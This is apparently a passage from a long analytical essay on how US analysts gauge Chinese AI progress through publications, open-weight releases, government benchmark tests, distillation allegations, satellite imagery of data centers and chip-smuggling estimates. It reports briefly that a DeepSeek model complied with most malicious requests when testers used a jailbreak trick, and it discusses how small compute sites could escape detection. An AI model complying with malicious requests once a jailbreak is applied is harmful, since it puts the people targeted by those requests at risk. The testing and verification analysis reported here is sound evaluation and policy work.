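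Looking back, they thought paper counts should also have alerted them, because Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked second in China for AI articles in Chinese journals in 2020. But it had ranked first in 2015, so the ranking was weak evidence of anything new, and the computing center was a better clue.

With this method, Hannas and colleagues could find only what Chinese institutions published, and only if they knew what to search for. Their keyword list included brain transplants and mind uploading but not large language models, even though their report described one from the Chinese company Baidu. The report came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At this stage, they were not trying to measure how capable Chinese systems were.

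### Where contact narrowed and where it held

Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists suspected of hiding ties to China, which made many researchers wary of working with Chinese colleagues. In May 2020, President Donald Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to institutions that the US government associated with China's military buildup. China's pandemic border closures also kept Americans out. By 2024 there were about 800 American students in China, according to the US ambassador, Nicholas Burns, compared with some 15,000 a decade earlier. The decline matters because monitoring like CSET's requires people who read Chinese well.

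The United States and China let their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation lapse in August 2024. They renewed it that December but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes two years of further measures meant to cut Chinese firms off from advanced AI hardware. The 2022 rules also stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a license, and many American engineers left within days. By imposing these rules, the US government gave up some of its own contact with the Chinese chip industry.

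A government that wants to keep a lead can have as much reason to act as one that fears it is behind. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was ahead and could not let China catch up, so the export controls do not fit the idea that a state competes harder because it thinks its rival is ahead.

Leading Chinese and Western scientists continued to meet unofficially, near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September. In Beijing they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Shanahan later discussed such meetings in DefenseScoop's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings*. The talks showed that some senior Chinese scientists shared Western fears of losing control of AI, but they did not speak for the government or for every company.

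The only official US-China meeting devoted to AI in these years took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, whom Transformer names among the people behind the export controls, helped lead the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The White House said afterward that the two sides had discussed AI safety and managing risks, and that the Americans had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side reported learning anything about the other's models or testing, and they issued no joint statement.

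In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees this as evidence of a growing international consensus. The agreement gave neither country a way to check the other's command systems.

Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and technology, met investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. According to a summary by the writer Gwern that Obsolete reprinted, Hsu found no interest in an AGI race. The Chinese expected to catch up within a few years if anything important happened, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear support from the top. This is a secondhand account of one person's conversations. It was also a poor guide to capability,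 because a Chinese company could get close to the leading American models while spending far less than a billion dollars on one run.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Days after Biden and Xi met, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. It also proposed banning China-based investors from holding board seats or information rights in American technology startups, which would reduce what China could learn about American work.

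The commission itself reported that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and like-minded countries had an advantage in advanced chips. Stokes (2024) had also discussed obstacles to the Chinese military's AI plans in testimony to the commission that February. The evidence that China was trying to reach AGI was much weaker. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Obsolete found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Obsolete also found basic errors in the report, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a definition of AGI that shifted between matching people and surpassing them.

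Obsolete was right that wanting to lead the world in AI is different from trying to build AGI. But the commission could have made a better case using work by Hannas and colleagues, who had already documented a state-supported institute for general AI in Beijing and several Chinese developers with AGI among their stated goals. They also read the 2017 plan as laying the groundwork for general AI. These findings were good evidence of interest, but not of a national crash program. Transformer points out that the Chinese government never made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led program to build AGI at scale would need.

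Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, defended it without claiming to know what China was doing. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead. This is worst-case planning, and a lack of evidence for a Chinese program could not refute it. Kuiken could point to DeepSeek as one such surprise, but what the company had built did not show that Beijing was running an AGI project. He also said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, which would be a reason to build it first even if China was not racing.

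## Open publication and open weights as a view of a rival, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, along with its weights and a technical paper. The news upset stock markets around the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Many experts had thought China was years behind. In late 2022 some put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, believes China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged (China Daily, 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*).

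The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a capabilities index. On this index the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only about 3 when R1 came out, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington research group SCSP. Americans learned within days of R1's release that they had underestimated their rival, whereas belief in the missile gap lasted about four years.

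People made this error even though they had access to DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek had published V3, the model it built R1 on, in December 2024, along with the weights and a detailed report. Few people outside the field paid attention until R1 was in the news. Some of them then probably overcorrected, since the gap on Epoch AI's index had grown back to about 9 points by November 2025.

### What outsiders can learn from a release

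An analyst with a model's weights can see its architecture and size, test its abilities, find out which requests it refuses and look for weaknesses. With the technical report, the analyst can also estimate how much computation went into training. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴ and labels both estimates "Confident". It labels the training computation of most Claude and Gemini models, whose weights are secret, "Unknown".

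Anyone can confirm the 37 billion active parameters from the published files, but outsiders have only DeepSeek's statement for the 14.8 trillion training tokens. A company could understate its token count to look more efficient than it was, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

The cost of R1 remained in dispute for a similar reason. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, based on chip rental prices, and later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. The first figure explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, and neither included the cost of buying the company's chips. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. But a House select committee concluded in 2025 that the company had relied at least partly on restricted chips, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). The weights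 cannot resolve the dispute because they do not show which chips were used in training.

Releases also leave out failed training runs, unfinished models and models used only internally. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models that are not public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it appears. American companies also have models they have not made public. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

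A developer's announcements can reveal some of what its published weights don't. When the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Competitors could learn from this that Z.ai had improved its model without a new large training run, which they could not have learned from satellite images.

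### How the US government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, began publishing tests of Chinese models in September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

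In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It fitted a statistical model used to score school exams, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

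CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. The two sets of results differ because V4 Pro did much better on some kinds of task than on others. In three mathematics competitions, it came within three points of GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Companies can train for public tests, and questions from those tests can end up in the training data, so a private test is better evidence of general ability.

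CAISI is not neutral. Its tasks include assessing adversaries' AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to its first report by claiming that "American AI dominates". But it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it has published findings that favor China. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one.

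CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much independence open weights give a tester. The agency downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on servers it controlled, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or swap in a safer version. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It found the model similar overall to one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private programming test GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

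Testers can also find things a developer would not advertise. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about politically sensitive subjects in several languages. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 percent for its answers in English.

A test in July 2026 came closer to the conditions evaluators would face without weights. American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 through the company's servers before it had published the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cybersecurity tests, and their overall score for K3 rested on a single benchmark and had an unusually wide margin of error. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still showed clearly that K3 was behind the best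 American models, though not precisely how far. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

### Two months or nine

Published estimates of the gap in 2026 range from less than two months to about nine. Zhang Yaqin puts it at two to three months. On the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, guesses about six months. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, says six to nine. In November, Ahmed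 (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Most of this disagreement comes from how people measure the gap, as several estimates for the same models show. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared Kimi K3 with American models on two indexes the week it came out. One index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. The other, from Epoch AI, infers a single underlying ability from many tests and gives credit for harder ones. Britain's AI Security Institute measured only cybersecurity, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

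| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI index, long-term trends | 6.1 | scaling01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 | CAISI |
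| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks, all fields | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 | AISI |

All these figures measure how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's level. In contrast, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This projected gap is larger because American progress had recently sped up. It is also more useful to an official deciding whether a delay is safe, though it depends on a forecast.

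Some sources give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, and Bloomberg Intelligence later put it at about 3 percent. A small difference in scores can correspond to a long lag, especially on tests where the best models already score close to the maximum. V4 Pro, for example, nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but trailed the American frontier by eight months overall.

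The estimated gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the date of the comparison. K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will tend to understate the gap, so an average is safer. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed models by about four months.

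These figures all use release dates, but a company may have had a model for months by then, which adds uncertainty that the figures don't include. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the company publicly released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller version of Mythos Preview. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests before release, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the real gap. The known American delays amount to roughly one to four months, while the choice of measure can change the estimate for the same Chinese model by five or six. Nobody outside China knows the corresponding delays there, although companies short of chips and customers have reason to release their best work quickly.

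DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its V4 release, according to The Cipher Brief. A company that publishes its weights gains less from boasting than Khrushchev did, because anyone can test its claims.

### Whose progress is it?

Analysts disagree about the gap and also about how Chinese companies closed it. One explanation is distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American companies object when a competitor distills theirs without permission, often through false accounts.

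The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the charge most strongly, in a November 2026 report. After a seven-month investigation that drew on classified briefings and on documents from American companies that use Chinese models, the committees found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They said federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

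The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic. It says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP, which compiled these figures, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. The figures also don't measure how much the companies benefited from what they collected. DeepSeek's share is small, yet its V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested when it came out.

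Chhabra thinks that without distillation the American lead would be close to 18 months instead of six to nine. He gave no calculation, and his company has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. Baker was more cautious and said China's many talented researchers would have very capable models even without it. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap is not by itself proof of what caused it.

Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder thought K3's weak cybersecurity results supported the charge. American companies block many cybersecurity answers, so a model trained on their output might well be weak there, but so might a model whose developers had concentrated on other things. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*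 (2026), researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Opus 4.8 had been out for less than three weeks when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which left little time to train on its output.

OpenAI made its charge about R1 within days of the model's release. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's output. It conceded that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' models. Chinese experts give more credit to domestic work. Zhang says China is finding its own path in efficient models, open-source development and industrial uses. The published papers partly support this view, since outsiders can read and reuse the methods in them. Scaling01 suggests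 that Chinese progress is also fast because following is easier than leading and because companies can aim their training at well-known public tests.

How much of China's AI capability is its own matters for racing as well as for credit. Early in December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They argue that a country considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be afterward. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, they would lose some of their momentum when American progress slowed, but if most of their progress is their own, they would keep closing the gap. It is hard to tell from published weights how much a model depends on American ones, because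 two models can perform equally well after learning in very different ways. The best evidence is in the access records of American companies, but Baker points out that each company sees only its own.

### How long Chinese companies will keep publishing

No agreement obliges Chinese companies to publish, so this source of visibility depends on their business plans and on Beijing's policy. Baker thinks free models attract customers to other products. Alibaba can sell them cloud computing, and smaller companies can charge for running the model. The House committees also point to state policy. They quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and say state funds and subsidized computing help the companies bear heavy losses.

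Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models closed. It published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but released the bigger Qwen3-Max that September only through its own servers. Epoch AI labels its estimate of Qwen3-Max's training computation "Speculative", compared with "Likely" for the open model. Foreigners can still test a closed model for as long as Alibaba gives them access, but they know less about how the company made it.

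Concern about misuse has also begun to slow publication. In August 2026 Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a license with few restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

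The next delay could be longer. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chhabra expects the Communist Party to become uneasy about releasing powerful cyber capabilities that anyone could use against China.

Some in Washington want restrictions for other reasons. The committees argue that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their example is a Z.ai model that an American developer judged comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That example suggests a lead of about five months, only a month shorter than assumed, though a month can matter to people repairing software. The committees want an American alternative to Chinese open models, better tracking of where Chinese models are in use, and penalties for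 illicit distillation. Congress has already barred the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, and in July Washington was debating wider limits on Chinese open models. Government laboratories could still be allowed to test the models under a ban on commercial use, but a Chinese ban on publication would prevent that testing.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing, foreign analysts would notice at once, but they would have trouble telling whether the reason was money, safety or a secret breakthrough. A planner preparing for the worst would assume the reason was a breakthrough.

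### China's view of American models

China has no comparable view of the leading American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, although some American companies publish weights and OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Chinese users can reach some of the secret-weight models through relay services that hide where a request comes from. They can learn what the public versions do, but not how large the models are, how much computation they needed or what they can do without their safeguards. CAISI has tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off, which no Chinese agency is known to have done.

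If poor visibility inflates estimates of a rival, the effect should therefore be stronger in Beijing than in Washington. There is little public evidence to test this. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help people find security flaws and turn them into weapons. He accurately described what the companies had announced, so his statement does not suggest exaggeration. His ministry's private estimate may be higher, but outsiders cannot see it.

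## Finding and measuring a rival's data centers and chips, 2025 to 2026

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, they would still need thousands of AI chips to train new ones, and buildings with enough power and cooling for the chips. Analysts abroad look for the buildings in satellite images and for the chips in sales and customs records. They usually state the result in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

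### From cooling towers to computing power

Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a site from news reports or company announcements, then look for it in commercial satellite images. They recognize an AI data center by its cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

The cooling equipment reveals the most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Equipment that can remove that much heat usually has to stand outside.

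The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They use manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The total, minus an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, is roughly the power available to the computers. They divide this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. The images do not show which chips are inside, so the researchers usually assume the owner installed the chips it was buying a few months earlier.

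Estimating a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment works well when researchers identify the equipment correctly. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow stated in a permit. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

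Other analysts can check only part of this work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis, a research company that also uses satellite images, sells its model to businesses and does not publish it.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

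In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers and probably do not house powerful AI chips. Counting buildings alone would therefore have overestimated the campus's AI computing capacity. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone and focused on four buildings in the other zones, which have enough cooling for 286 MW of computers.

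They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored smears on the fans indicated the blades were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their computing equipment at about 170 MW. This figure allows for empty racks, since reports suggest only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are occupied.

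Cottier and Bye inferred from estimates of Huawei's chip sales that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Their 90 percent confidence range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, partly because they inferred both the type and the number of chips. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March, which seemed plausible.

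The largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Even if Horinger had the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, Colossus 2 would still have about eight times as much. Horinger may not be China's largest site, though. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and examined only the leading candidates in depth, so they could have missed a large site elsewhere.

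Chinese officials also publish totals. According to China Daily, the group of data center parks that includes both sites had 273,000 petaflops of AI computing power in May 2026 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That would be about 276,000 H100-equivalents if officials counted calculations with 16-bit numbers, or half that many if they counted faster 8-bit calculations. Epoch AI's later estimates for the two sites add up to about 204,000. The figures are similar in size, but the official one is too ambiguous to confirm the satellite estimates.

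### How small a site can go unnoticed

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well outsiders could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They conclude that satellites can reveal most data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary buildings.

Large data centers are easier to spot than small ones mainly because of their cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square meters but typically needs large cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets.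 One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with what look like ordinary air conditioners.

The 10 MW figure comes from a computer program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four below 10 MW, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this single study, that a greater effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

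A national search would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would give analysts 1,000 false leads to check by other means. Electricity records could help, because data centers draw heavy power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. A hostile government would also have to let its utilities share the records.

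A hidden site near the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At a fifth of their top speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that in about ten days, and 1,000 could do it in a little over three months. A training run 100 times larger would take the bigger site more than two and a half years, so a country that wanted to overtake the leading American companies would need much larger sites or many small ones working together. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the threshold to become less reassuring as better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability requires and developers get better at training across several sites.

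### Accounting for the chips

Analysts can also start from chip sales. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and their financial accounts show roughly how many they have sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines these accounts with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to estimate who bought the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many AI chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They describe the figures as numbers of chips, but the figures probably measure computing power, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese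 technology, gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

The missing million H100-equivalents are a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A single site holding all of them would need about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the 10 MW at which satellites become useful for detection. To keep every site below that threshold, a government would have to spread the chips over at least 100 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a single site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

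However, records of who bought a chip don't show where it is. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had found the data centers for only 15 percent of the world's chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had covered 46 percent of global AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it has found are in the United States. The ownership records also leave out smuggling, so a chip listed under a company in Singapore may be running in China.

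### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legal supply chains, which gave a median of 530,000. It separately estimated how many chips dealers in China were selling, which gave a median of 700,000.

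The known allegations cover almost 300,000 chips, about nine-tenths of them in two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that all the missing chips reached China.

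Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is discovered. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 percent were discovered and 3 million if only 10 percent were. A single new case can also change the estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it.

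ChinaTalk estimates total smuggling at 452,000 chips, and an earlier CNAS study estimated 140,000 for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's researchers borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route.

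Reports of planned purchases are harder to use for estimating how many chips a rival has. Quartz describes plans by Chinese companies to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China. These plans show that the companies wanted the chips, but they may never have obtained them.

### Rented computing and the higher estimates

ChinaTalk also estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad:

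| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented or used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A companion article by Nick Corvino estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same result. ChinaTalk still considers its figure accurate only to within a factor of ten. A reader pointed out that a Chinese official had put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official counted 16-bit calculations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China.

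The largest and least certain part of China's computing capacity is what Chinese companies use abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. American export rules generally permit this. Satellite searches of China can't reveal it, and an image of a data center in Malaysia doesn't show who is using the computers. But the owners, many of them American, know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. Washington could learn much more about this overseas use, without Beijing's help, by requiring American companies to report it.

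*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for what China rents from American cloud companies alone. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for China's capacity from all sources. It is a ceiling based on how much computing power American cloud companies own, so a planner who treated it as an estimate would be planning for the worst case. The post's main conclusion is that nobody knows how much Chinese companies actually rent.

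Other high figures measure different things. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, forecasts that Chinese companies will have remote access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This happens to match ChinaTalk's total but covers only foreign cloud computing. Its figure for 2026 is about 1 million, close to ChinaTalk's.

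Analysts can also easily count the same chips twice. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that become chips, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND estimated their combined computing power as equal to about 1 million H100s, far more than most estimates of smuggling at the time. But Huawei needed these dies to make its Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which ChinaTalk counts as Chinese-made. Adding RAND's million to ChinaTalk's total would therefore count many of the dies twice.

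Production limits make a vast secret stock of Chinese-made chips unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply. A large hidden program would therefore need foreign chips, which leave records outside China.

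### Concealment and a military complex in Beijing

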